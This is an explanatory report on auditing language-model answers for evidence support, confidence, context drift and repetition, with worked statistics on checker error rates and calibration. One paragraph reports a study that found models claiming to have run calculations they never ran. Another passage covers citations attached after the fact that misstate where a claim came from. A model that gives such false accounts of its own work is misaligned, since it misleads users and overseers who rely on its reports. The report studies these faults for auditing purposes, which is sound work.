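# Auditing finished language model answers for evidence support, stated confidence, context drift and repetition

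## What an audit of a finished answer examines

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The finished answer is a document that people can examine later, as they would a contract or a set of accounts. An auditor takes one such answer and looks for faults in it, without trying to improve the model or predict what it will write next.

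Audits are useful because language models write fluent sentences whether or not evidence supports them. Many systems now give the model documents to write from. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a search step fetches passages and the model writes its answer from them, often with citations. An auditor can check the answer against such documents, search results or data, which this report calls the supplied material.

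The audit checks whether the supplied material supports what the answer states, and whether the evidence warrants the confidence of the wording. It also checks for context drift, which is a departure from earlier instructions, facts or commitments that still apply. Finally, it checks for repetition and format breakdown. The format breaks down when the answer doesn't keep its required structure, length or syntax, or doesn't finish.

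### The reading-room example

An invented case has all four kinds of fault in a few lines. A library supplies a model with this notice:

> The reading room is open Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 17:00. Visitors may borrow up to four items. A survey of 40 visitors suggests evening opening might be popular.

Earlier in the conversation the user asked for at most five sentences and for times on the 24-hour clock. The user then asks about visiting, and the model answers:

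> The reading room opens at 9:00 on weekdays. Visitors may borrow up to six items. Parking is free. Visitors certainly want evening opening. It closes at 5 pm. It closes at 5 pm.

The first sentence is fine. The second conflicts with the notice, which allows four items. The notice neither supports nor contradicts the third. The fourth replaces "suggests" and "might" with "certainly" and generalizes from 40 people to visitors in general. The fifth gives the right hour, since 5 pm is 17:00, but ignores the request for the 24-hour clock. The sixth repeats the fifth word for word, which takes the answer over its limit of five sentences. The model stopped after this one repeat, so it is not yet a loop, in which repetition sustains itself, often until the output limit cuts it off.

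Someone who saw only the answer would notice the repetition and might question the word "certainly". They would need to compare the answer with the notice and the earlier instruction to find the other faults.

### The response record

The auditor works from a response record, which consists of the finished answer and the instructions, supplied material, earlier turns and settings that produced it. Each check requires a different part of the record.

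| Check | What to save besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Evidence support | Full text of the supplied material as the model received it; earlier turns, to settle what words like "it" refer to |
| Confidence | The supplied material; token probabilities, where the provider releases them |
| Context drift | The instructions and every earlier turn, in order |
| Repetition and format | The answer unedited; the required format; the output limit; the reason for stopping |
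| All four | Date, model requested, model that answered, settings |

An audit examines why the text stopped, because a text cut off at the output limit can look just like one that the model ended there itself. It also needs the earlier turns of the conversation, even to check evidence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example of a system that answers "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. Nobody can check that sentence without the earlier turns, which identify the man and the album.

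Ordinary logging may not capture enough for an audit. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the random seed and the reason for stopping. But the instructions, chat history and answer are all "Opt-In", with a warning that they may contain sensitive information, so a developer could follow the standard and still record almost no text for an auditor to read. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* calls for only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, and it has no field for token probabilities.

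Privacy is a legitimate reason to keep less. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that records the model, temperature and seed of each run but by default stores only hashes of the prompts and responses, with the full text available on request. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a text produced later is the original, but only if someone kept the text.

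The model's name is weaker evidence of what produced an answer than it seems. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports 248,400 calls over 13 months in which language models made investment decisions about start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model, still sold under the same dated identifier, showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later; the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. The prompt files were identical to the byte, so the prompts were not the cause. But the 2025 logs did not include the name of the model that had actually answered, and Facchini could establish the change but not explain it. In another case, Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to its successor on 8 October 2026 and announced this in a changelog.

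Running the question again is a poor substitute for saving the answer. Even with the model unchanged, rounding differences between machines or batch sizes can make seemingly identical runs diverge, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), and users of a commercial service usually cannot control the numerical precision. A record can be enough to audit a finished answer without making the run repeatable. In the work behind *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), language-model sessions extracted claims from papers, and nobody logged the exact model version. The paper calls the result "auditable but not re-executable" because a reader can check every extracted field against the saved sources but cannot reproduce the extraction.

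### Support, truth and the other terms

The auditor first splits the answer into claims, which are single statements that can be checked on their own. The auditor then marks each claim as supported if the supplied material backs it, contradicted if the material conflicts with it, or without evidence if the material does neither. Under the strict rule, an answer passes only if every claim is supported.

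Rashkin and colleagues test support by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is a source and s is a statement. They deliberately avoid judging whether s is a fact and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. An answer that says parking at the library is free may be true, but it is unsupported if the library's notice doesn't mention parking. If the library cut its borrowing limit to three last week and forgot to update the notice, "up to four items" would be supported but false. An auditor who has only the supplied material can judge whether a claim is supported, but needs other sources to judge whether it is true.

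Before applying the three verdicts, an audit has to decide how to treat sources that disagree. Under the labelling instructions in *RARR* (2022), a sentence counts as attributed if any piece of evidence supports it, even if another piece contradicts it. Those in *Where did you get that?* (2025) make refutation a separate question, so one source passage can both support a statement and refute it. Neither rule is wrong, but they can give different results. If the library had supplied an older notice as well, with a limit of six items, the first rule would count the answer's second sentence as attributed, while the second would also record the conflict.

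A checker is any program or model that gives a verdict on an answer or a claim. A checker that is a language model is called a judge model. Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a checker finds faults. Suppose a batch of answers contains 16 faulty claims, and a checker flags ten claims, eight of them correctly. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 8/10 or 0.80. Its recall is the share of faulty claims that it flags, 8/16 or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50), or about 0.62. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be. In research on citations, precision instead means the share of citations that are correct, and recall means the share of statements that have an accurate citation.

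Stated confidence is the certainty that an answer's wording expresses, in numbers or in words such as "certainly" and "may". Internal confidence is the model's certainty as estimated from its token probabilities, or from how closely its answers agree when someone asks the same question many times. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the share of statements that turn out to be true, so about 80 per cent of statements made with 80 per cent confidence should be true. Calibration is calculated across many statements, so an auditor cannot judge it from a single answer. The auditor can still compare the answer's wording with its evidence, as in the comparison above between "certainly" and a survey that "suggests".

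### What the text cannot reveal

A citation does not necessarily show where a statement came from, because the model may have produced the statement from its training and then attached a passage that happens to fit. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this as a misleading facade of credibility. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it post-rationalization, and counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that contains exactly that. The output would be identical whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it.

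Wallat and colleagues had to change the model's input to detect the difference. They took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for cited answers, appended them to other passages, and ran the model again. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, and 57% of the time if it had been retrieved but not cited in the first answer.

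Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one variant, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage gave rates of 79 to 90%, but the control rate was 100%, so the high rates came from how they had picked the passages. For passages that were retrieved but not cited, the control rate was zero, and the citation followed the planted words for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia and for 2.9% on web text. The difference between these rates and the earlier 57% could come from the model or from the scoring, and the two studies don't show which.

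In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon. A reader who follows the citation finds the right words there, so "the audit passes and the provenance is still wrong." Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the passage, citing it might count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, and they did not check flagged cases by hand to see how often that was so. Either way, determining whether a passage influenced an answer takes new runs with altered inputs, and a response record contains only one run.

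The same limit applies when an answer reports an action. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of stored answers for claims that a machine had run a calculation and returned a result. Two domain experts checked the suspicious claims against the code that actually ran and its output, and confirmed that ten were fabricated. The search matched words, so ten is a minimum, not an estimate of how common the behaviour is. Better records solve this problem, unlike the one with citations. If the system can use tools, the response record should include each tool call and its result.

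### Measuring how easy an answer is to audit

Deep research agents search the literature, plan their own work and write long reports. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that these agents should save the links between claims and evidence as they write, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later. An agent can write a report in minutes, but tracing which passage supports which sentence takes longer. The researchers think a log of the agent's actions helps little, because it lists the searches and code that ran without connecting them to particular claims. They call an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a provenance graph. The graph links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, and labels each link, for example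 as "supports" or "contradicts".

They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the number of claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by the number of all claims.
- Provenance soundness is the share of claim–source citation pairs in which the source really backs the claim, judged by whether a score between 0 and 1 for the strength of support exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the number of conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by the number that exist.
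- Audit effort is the average time in minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and the cited sources. Counting the steps and sources in the path serves as a cheap stand-in.

Coverage measures whether claims are linked to sources, and soundness measures whether those links are valid. "Parking is free" has no link to the library's notice, so it would lower coverage. If the answer had cited the notice for "six items", that citation would be invalid and would lower soundness. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented report of three claims and four sources. Without explicit links, the report scores 0.33 on coverage, 0.25 on soundness (one valid citation pair of four) and 0 on contradiction transparency, because it does not disclose two conflicts. With explicit links, it scores 1.0 on all three.

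The paper is a perspective piece, and its measures are easier to define than to compute. To measure contradiction transparency, someone must first find every conflict among the sources. If the model writes the reasoning steps in the graph, they are open to the same doubt as its citations. Rasheed and colleagues do answer several objections. They argue that bigger models won't make auditing unnecessary, because a reader needs to know which source backs a claim even when the claim is correct, which seems right. They also argue that although checking slows things down, a short delay prevents much longer repairs later. That may be so, but they report no measured audit times.

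*LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents Project Comprehension, a framework that treats each output as an artifact for later analysis, as a forensic examiner would, and assesses how a person making a decision would probably interpret it. Raters scored 240 answers to maritime and military-style prompts, such as whether an approaching object is a ship. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: how clearly it communicates uncertainty, how plausible it is, how well it helps understanding, how openly it indicates its basis, how easy it is to act on, and whether it merits a follow-up. The researchers averaged plausibility, help with understanding and ease of action into a score for surface quality. This score correlated only moderately (0.54) with openness about the basis, and 14.6% of the answers looked strong but gave little indication of their basis.

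That percentage is less reliable than it looks, because the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.04 and 0.23 across the six dimensions, and 0.13 for openness about the basis. Nias and colleagues attribute the low figures to genuine ambiguity in the answers. That may be right, but agreement would also be low if the raters had understood the rating scale differently, in which case some of the 14.6% would be noise. The raters also did not check claims against documents, so an answer that clearly named its sources but misreported all of them could still get full marks for openness.

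## What follows from the definitions alone

An auditor who has a verdict on every claim still has to combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer. Each supported claim scores 1 and every other claim scores 0. The strict rule takes the lowest score, so a single 0 fails the answer. Averaging gives the share of claims that the supplied material supports.

The library answer has six sentences, each treated here as one claim. The notice supports only three of them: the opening time and both statements of the closing time. The average is 3/6, or 0.50, and the answer fails the strict rule. Without the repeated sentence, the average would be 2/5, or 0.40. Repeating a supported claim therefore raises the average even though repetition is a fault, so an auditor who averages should count each distinct claim once.

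Under the strict rule, an answer that makes no claims passes because it contains no unsupported claim. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) adopts this as a convention. A system that declined every request would then pass every time, so a pass rate means little unless the auditor also reports how many answers made at least one claim.

For short answers the choice of rule makes little difference. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, derive the correlation between the strict verdict and the average when each of M sentences has the same chance p of support, independently of the others. Its square is

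M p^(M−1) / (1 + p + p² + … + p^(M−1)).

Suppose each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being supported, and an answer passes the strict rule only if every sentence is supported. The correlation between an answer's average support and whether it passes is then 0.95 for three sentences and 0.55 for twenty. Only 12% of twenty-sentence answers pass, so most fail despite a high average. This matters for the next section because people who give one verdict on a whole summary often seem to average over its sentences.

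Scoring a batch of answers also requires choosing whether to average the answers' scores or pool their claims. If one answer makes two claims, both supported, and another makes eighteen, of which nine are supported, the mean of the two scores is 0.75, but the share of all twenty claims with support is 11/20, or 0.55. *DisasterVLG* (2026) reports both kinds of figure and notes that pooling gives longer responses more weight. The mean suits someone who wants to know how well supported a typical answer is, while the pooled figure describes a typical claim.

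### False alarms in long answers

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims. A flawless answer of 20 claims passes the strict rule only if the checker gets all 20 right, which happens with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of such answers fail.

| Claims in a flawless answer | Flagged, at 5% false alarms per claim | Flagged, at 1% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
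| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

To keep false alarms at 5% of flawless 20-claim answers, the checker must wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of supported claims. Averaging is much less sensitive to such errors. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a checker with error rate ε gives a flawless answer of any length an expected average of 1 − ε, so a 5% error rate gives 0.95.

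If one of the 20 claims is faulty and the checker catches 80% of faults, it flags the answer 92% of the time. This is higher than 80% only because, in about 12% of cases, the checker misses the fault but raises a false alarm on another claim. It also flags 64% of answers with no faults, so a flag on a long answer is weak evidence of a fault. An auditor who uses the strict rule should therefore look at the flagged claims as well as the verdict.

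The 64% figure assumes that the checker's errors on different claims are independent. If they always occurred together, for example because the checker misread the notice and then rejected every claim, it would flag only 5% of flawless answers. If they never occurred together, it would flag all of them, since 20 claims at 5% each add up to 100%. The definitions alone therefore allow any figure from 5% to 100%. Real errors probably cluster to some extent because the claims share a source and a style, which would put the figure below 64%.

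### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error measures how far a speaker is from perfect calibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as the average absolute difference between the stated probability and the frequency of true statements among those given that probability. Few statements have exactly the same number attached, so in practice researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compute

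Σ (n_b / n) × |share true in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of statements in bin b and n the total.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. It needs no bins. Zero is the best possible value on both measures.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and seven are true. All ten fall in one bin, so the calibration error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. A stated confidence of 50% for every claim would also give 0.25, and 70% would give 0.21.

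When a speaker gives every claim in a set the same probability s, and a share t of the claims is true, the Brier score equals (s − t)² + t(1 − t), here 0.04 + 0.21. The 0.04 is the squared calibration gap. The 0.21 would remain even if the speaker were perfectly calibrated, and reducing it would require giving higher probabilities to the true claims than to the false ones. Expected calibration error does not measure that skill. Someone who says "70%" about everything and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero, but listeners can't use the number to decide which claims to trust.

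A low calibration error can mislead in other ways. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low error. A model that is right 97% of the time and always states 99% confidence has an error of only 0.02, although it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Binning can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose half the statements in a bin carry 82% confidence and 98% of them are true, while the other half carry 98% confidence and 82% of them are true. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin shows no gap, even though confidence is off by 16 points in each half.

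Both measures need numbers, so an auditor must use a table to convert words like "certainly" into probabilities, and the result depends on the table. A later section covers a different measurement, which compares the answer's wording with the model's internal confidence.

### Why one answer proves little

A single claim is either true or false, so only a collection of claims can match a stated confidence of 90%. Even for a collection, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that nobody observes the true conditional probabilities, and grouping claims into bins by confidence only estimates them.

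Ten claims are a very small sample. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten independent claims at 90%, the chance that seven or fewer are correct is about 7%, so an auditor who examined a hundred such answers would expect about seven to look at least as bad as the example. With 20 claims, the chance that 70% or fewer are correct falls to about 1%. A small sample can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. If only 70% of a model's "90%" claims are correct, it will still get at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time.

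The measured error is also too high on average in small samples, because chance gaps in either direction count as miscalibration. For the perfectly calibrated speaker with ten claims at 90%, the expected calibration error averages 0.07, although the true value is zero. With a thousand such claims, it would average below 0.01. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses a squared version of the measure and finds that the bias of the binned estimate becomes negligible only when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of statements.

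Claims within one answer are rarely independent. If a model mistakes one George Harrison for another, its sentences about his age, birthplace and first album may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, ten claims stated at 90% confidence are either all right or all wrong, and a perfectly calibrated speaker gets all ten wrong 10% of the time. For milder dependence, statisticians calculate the equivalent number of independent claims as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of claims and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. With r at 0.3, ten claims carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The usual remedy is to gather many answers and treat each answer, rather than each claim, as the unit when computing the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues do this for their checkers' error rates by resampling whole summaries, because the sentences within a summary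 are correlated.

Calibration over a larger collection of answers depends on which questions someone chooses to include. A model whose stated confidence is always 90%, and which is right on 100% of history questions and 80% of medical ones, is perfectly calibrated over an equal mix of the two but overconfident on medicine alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports this pattern in judge models. Several look reasonably calibrated across all subject areas combined, but pooling can hide substantial drift within single areas. A statement about calibration should therefore name the kind of question it covers.

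### Correcting a flag rate

An audit often reports the share of answers that its checker flagged, such as 24%. This can differ from the share of answers that are faulty. The relationship between the two depends on the checker's sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound answers it does not flag.

Let θ be the true share of faulty answers. Flags come from faulty answers that the checker catches and from sound answers that it wrongly flags:

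flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a checker with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 flags 24% of answers, the share of answers that are faulty, θ, is 0.14/0.70, or 20%. In a thousand answers, 200 are faulty and the checker flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 sound ones, for a total of 240.

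Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the raw rate errs in a predictable direction. For the checker above, the raw rate is too high when fewer than a third of answers are faulty and too low when more are. When faults are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, as *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows by simulation for disease tests. At a true rate of 1%, this checker flags 10.7% of answers. Perfect sensitivity would barely change that figure, but a specificity of 0.99 would cut it to 1.8%.

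The auditor estimates the two error rates by having people label some answers and running the checker on the same ones. If the labelled sample is small, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which describes a deployed checker that flagged nothing, concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative when the checker is insensitive. For example, if 5% of answers are faulty and the checker catches a fifth of them with no false alarms, the chance that it flags none of 100 answers is more than a third.

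The human labels can also be wrong, in which case the measured error rates describe the checker's agreement with the labellers, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are faulty, labellers who catch every fault but wrongly mark 5% of sound answers as faulty will mark 240 answers. A perfect checker flags only the 200 that are faulty, so its sensitivity appears to be 200/240, or 0.83, rather than 1.

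### When the error rates shift

The labelled sample need not contain the same share of faulty answers as the audited batch. Sensitivity is measured within the faulty answers and specificity within the sound ones, so neither depends on the mix of the two, whereas precision does. Suppose half the labelled sample is faulty, precision there is 0.89, and 18% of the unflagged answers are faulty. An auditor who applied those two figures to the batch with 24% flagged would estimate a fault rate of 35%, although the true rate is 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction by sensitivity and specificity for this reason. They state that it requires the checker to behave the same way on both sets, given the true label.

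A difference in answer length alone can violate that condition. The checker described earlier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and catches 80% of faults, with independent errors. On five-claim answers with at most one fault, its specificity under the strict rule is 0.77 and its sensitivity is 0.84. On a batch of flawless 20-claim answers, the same checker flags 64%. Correcting that figure with the five-claim rates gives an estimated fault rate of 68%, although the true rate is zero and the checker's performance on single claims is unchanged.

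The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a mismatch in the error rates shifts the corrected estimate more when J is small. In the running example, where J is 0.7, a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the flag rate by four points and the corrected estimate by nearly six, to 26%. If J were 0.3, the same four-point rise in the flag rate would move the estimate by 13 points.

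Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case in which correcting for the judge's errors made the estimate much worse. Two models answered biology questions from an exam benchmark, and Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points. A judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below −19. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), so no shared pair of error rates could suit both. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded the true difference, but it ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before trusting any correction, and weakening the claim when J is low.

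Often nobody has checked whether error rates measured on the labelled set also hold for the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on a classifier that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The labelled set had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, but the study also corrects the rate for those pairs. It calls the assumption that the error rates hold there "plausible but untested".

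### Using bounds on the checker's error

An auditor who doubts the exact error rates may still be willing to say that they are no worse than certain values. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what follows. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, the true rate lies between

(flag rate + b − 1) / b and (flag rate) / a,

cut off at 0 and 1. With 24% flagged, a = 0.80 and b = 0.90, the range is 15.6% to 30%. The low end applies if the checker misses nothing and has as many false alarms as b allows, and the high end if it has no false alarms and misses as much as a allows. Weaker guarantees of 0.70 and 0.85 widen the range to between 11% and 34%. These ranges leave out sampling error in the 24%.

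Chen and colleagues also prove that without such a guarantee, the flags are consistent with every true rate from 0 to 100%. Adding more judge models does not solve this, because models share training data and may make the same mistakes. The full range remains possible even if we assume that faulty answers get at least as many flags as sound ones. Narrowing it requires outside evidence about accuracy, and the resulting range is valid only if the guarantees hold for the audited answers as well as the labelled ones.

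Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether the fault rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate the limit into a flag rate and then subtract a margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the checker. In the running example, a limit of 25% faulty answers becomes a flag rate of 27.5%. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 checker verdicts and 100 human labels, 20 of them on faulty answers. The flag rate must then be below 21.5% to keep the risk of passing a bad system at about 5%. The observed flag rate of 24% fails the test, although the corrected fault rate estimate of 20% is under the limit.

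*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fault rate and the checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together. It uses constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the allowed combination of the three rates that makes the observed data most probable. The data are the human labels and checker verdicts on the labelled answers, and the checker's verdicts on the unlabelled ones. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate must each stay within an interval computed from the labelled answers, by default one with a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the checker flagged 16 of 20 faulty labelled answers and 8 of 80 sound ones, sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 0.67 and 0.87, and the false-alarm rate between 0.07 and 0.15. If it then flagged far more of the unlabelled answers than expected, a higher false-alarm rate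 could explain only part of the excess, and the estimated fault rate would have to rise.

Their formulas show how much joint estimation helps in the running example. The simple correction gives 20% with a margin of about 10 points either way. The 100 human labels alone, if they are a random sample of the same answers, give a margin of 8 points. A joint fit without constraints reduces it to about 6, and knowing the checker's error rates exactly would reduce it to about 3. The constraints are meant to bring the margin part of the way from 6 to 3. On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe replies, they reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with the strongest alternatives. Fitting separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more and less confident increased the reduction to as much as 30%. The gains were largest when there were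 few labels.

Wrong constraints bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove that when the error rates are fixed at single values, this bias remains however much data the auditor collects. They also prove that, in this case, at a fault rate of 20%, a mistake in the false-alarm rate causes four times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity. They have no such proof for intervals, and they note that the method uses the same labels both to set the intervals and to fit the model. The intervals account only for the small size of the labelled sample. If the audited answers are longer than the labelled ones, or come from a different model, the true error rates may lie outside the intervals, and the fit would then be wrong for the same reason as the simple correction.

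## How people label support, and where they disagree

Researchers score checkers against human labels. The labeling task in its present form comes largely from Rashkin and colleagues, who turned the "According to P, s" test into instructions for paid raters. They call an answer that passes "attributable to identified sources".

### The attribution guidelines

A rater first reads the answer and any earlier turns, without the source, and says whether all of the answer's information is understandable. The rater sees the source only after answering "yes", and then says whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, since raters who can see it may use it to fill the gaps in a vague answer.

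Under the instructions, raters fail an answer if its wording misleads, if it leaves out important context or if it changes even a slight detail. They give one verdict on the whole answer, partly because statements that the source supports individually can mislead when combined, for example by putting events in the wrong order. An audit that checks claims only one at a time would miss such faults.

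Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad labeled the answers after pilot rounds in which they justified every rating in writing. Five of them judged each answer, and the majority verdict became the label. Across four datasets, pairs of raters agreed on whether an answer was supported 88 to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. With practice, the average time to rate a conversational answer fell from 137 seconds to 73, and the time for a news summary fell from 308 to 264.

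Two of the researchers also labelled 50 examples from each of two datasets. Alpha between the raters and these researchers was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61, and the researchers were usually more critical. Several disagreements were about names. For example, one passage says that "mayer" created a charitable fund, and the raters accepted an answer crediting John Mayer, but the researchers did not. On whether a news summary was understandable, the raters and researchers agreed no more than chance would predict (−0.04). High agreement among trained raters therefore shows that they read the instructions the same way, but other careful readers may read them differently.

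### Second looks at RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a widely used collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. Its annotators marked each span (stretch of text) that the documents contradict or don't support. Two people labelled each answer. According to the blogger cobusgreyling, they agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and cases where they differed widely got a further review.

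They still seem to have missed a great deal. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company Blue Guardrails had two annotators independently re-examine 408 of the examples, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Part of that rise may come from a stricter standard or from cutting the text into smaller pieces. The company also has its own detector, which *Hallucination Detection Comparison* ranks far above its rivals, so it has an interest in tests that favor sensitive detectors.

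Yu and colleagues relabelled all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set and found 1.68 times as many faulty answers and 3.1 times as many faulty spans as the original annotators had. They marked at least one fault in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. Of the 3,540 new spans, 39% generalize beyond the source and 25% get a number or a piece of logic wrong. For example, one source says that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Other new faults are more a matter of judgement. One source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and Yu and colleagues marked "a common route to Syria" as a fault.

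A language model first judged all 2,675 answers, and two of the researchers then reviewed only the 1,546 on which it disagreed with the original label. The other 1,129 kept their original labels. This can favour checkers that are themselves language models, because they may miss the same faults as the first model. If that model and the original annotators both overlooked a fault, the answer stays labelled as sound. A checker that also misses the fault is then scored as correct, while one that finds it is scored as raising a false alarm.

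The advantage is probably small when the score only counts whole answers. The researchers inspected 70 of the unreviewed labels and found more than 98% correct, so at most one was wrong. Even so, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, or some 90 of the 1,129 answers. Checker scores are inconclusive. From the 408 examples to the wider set, recall rose for a small trained classifier and for the researchers' own model-based checker, but fell for another method that uses a language model.

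It is unclear how independent the reviewers were of the model. Yu and colleagues describe the 1,546 answers first as those the model flagged for review, and elsewhere as those whose new labels differ from the old. If both descriptions are exact, the reviewers overturned the original label every time the model flagged an answer. The model may have been right every time, which would be remarkable, or its flags may have influenced the reviewers. Relabelling a random sample without seeing the original label or the model's verdict would show which explanation is correct.

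### Ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Some disagreements persist no matter how carefully people read. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example consisted of a document, a statement and a human label. Four language models judged every example. The researchers kept the 344 examples on which at least one model contradicted the label and an additional model approved that model's reasoning on three criteria.

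Two people from a group of five authors then read each of these hard cases and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. Each example took about four minutes, and the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of them in the first round. After another round to correct their own mistakes, they judged that 117 examples were mislabelled (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong on the remaining 68.

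They sorted the ambiguous examples into four kinds, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | The document | The statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called "Richardson" | Names Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic: the wording has several readings | 29.6% | A betting company says of its tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologizes |
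| Knowledge: the reader needs an outside fact | 20.1% | Lists a language's consonants in phonetic symbols | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | Gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

The word "around" ought to settle the last case. The others depend on the instructions. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to assume nothing beyond the text, which would count against "Terry", as it did against "John Mayer". In their basic prompt, Seo and colleagues told models to accept a statement if the document strongly implies it. OpenAI's model o1 labeled 87% of the contextually ambiguous statements as supported under that prompt, and 60% under a prompt with stricter rules and nine worked examples.

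Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks. A language model had removed roughly 42% of the statements as too vague or subjective to verify before they did the count. Nobody reread the examples that the selection passed over, so some errors probably remain there.

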